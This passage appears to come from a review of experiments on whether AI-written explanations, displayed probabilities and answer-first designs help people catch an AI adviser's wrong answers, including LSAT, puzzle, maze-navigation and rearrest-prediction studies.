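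An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of a written argument against the text. Explanations for a car's price or a stranger's income are harder to check, because the facts in them, such as mileage or education, may be relevant but don't settle the question. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the answer.

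The visual puzzles also contain everything needed to solve them, but written reasons didn't help there. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people had to spend effort translating the words back into shapes. In their second puzzle study, of 100 students, those who saw written reasons corrected 16% of the AI's wrong answers, while those who instead saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 38%. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

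The students didn't use all the useful information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the same answers after the experiment. It accepted the AI's top choice when that choice's probability was far enough above the next highest, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students. Because the rule was applied after the experiment, it may do less well on new puzzles.

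But being able to check an explanation is evidently not enough. A third group of LSAT students saw human experts' reasons from Bansal and colleagues' materials and was right only 55.5% of the time. Bansal and colleagues had also found no significant benefit from explanations on LSAT questions. The quality of the newer AI's reasons may explain the difference, but Cohen and colleagues' result comes from 20 students per group and only four wrong AI answers. If those four came with unusually weak arguments, the result would not apply to an AI whose mistakes are harder to spot. Even in this study, students who saw the reasons left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

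### Choosing explanations by simulating the listener

The explanations discussed so far took little account of who would read them. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) used a model of the listener to predict which explanations would help. Fifty people saw complete maps of 24 small mazes with obstacles and wrote 1,200 explanations of how to reach a hidden treasure. The listener would see only the squares around her.

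To score an explanation, a language model (DeepSeek-R1) first turned it into a rough plan and an estimate of which places were worth heading for. A simulated listener with the same limited view then tried to follow these. If she got stuck, the language model interpreted the explanation again. After several attempts, the explanation received a score of

c × success rate − a × average number of reinterpretations − b × length of the shortest successful path,

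where a, b and c are weights. Zhou and colleagues also use the Boltzmann formula to describe how people choose what to say, with this score taking the place of utility.

For each map, they selected three explanations, with high, medium and low scores. Another fifty people, who could see the maps, rated the higher-scoring explanations as more helpful. Then 150 people navigated with one explanation per map, and fifty navigated without any. Explanations shortened the average path by 7.7 steps, and each increase in quality, from low to medium or from medium to high, shortened it by about 3.7 more.

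This is good evidence that modelling what the listener can see and do helps to pick useful explanations, but weaker evidence about whether explanations help people judge AI advice. The directions told people things they couldn't see, so even a rational receiver would have benefited from them. The writers also knew where the treasure was and were trying to help, so a bad explanation was usually just vague, and navigators had little reason to suspect they were being sent the wrong way. To use the method for fallible advice, a designer would have to simulate the listener with both right and wrong answers, and favour explanations that help the listener spot the wrong ones.

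The simulated listener also differed from real ones. It did well with 19 explanations that people didn't rate highly, which averaged 17 words and often named a landmark. It did badly with 15 that people rated highly, which averaged 35 words and often counted out the steps. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to the language model, which handled long instructions poorly. A system that relied on this listener would therefore tend to choose directions that people find too short.

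### Thinking before seeing the answer

Another way to help people judge advice is to make them think before they read it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied designs that do this, called cognitive forcing, in 2021. One version asks people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary of the evidence, cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but takes more effort.

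Later findings are less clear. Guo and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation from the start, and others saw it only after making their own prediction. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to change it. In the first puzzle study, everyone answered before seeing the AI's choice. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, students switched to it 82% of the time if they had the lowest confidence in their own answer, and 36% of the time if they had the highest. This is sensible if their confidence reflects how likely they are to be right, but otherwise they will reject good advice when they most need it.

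Measuring appropriate reliance often involves a similar step. Guo and colleagues' method requires people to answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected decisions in more than one stage. Such experiments may therefore underestimate how readily people accept AI advice in everyday use, when they don't have to think first.

Overreliance can also fall without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. The doctor who followed the AI at random did worse when she followed it less. Answering before she saw the AI's advice would help her if she could recognise a blurred image but hadn't bothered to look. If she doesn't know that the AI struggles with blurred images, she also needs to be told, or to see enough of its mistakes to learn this herself.
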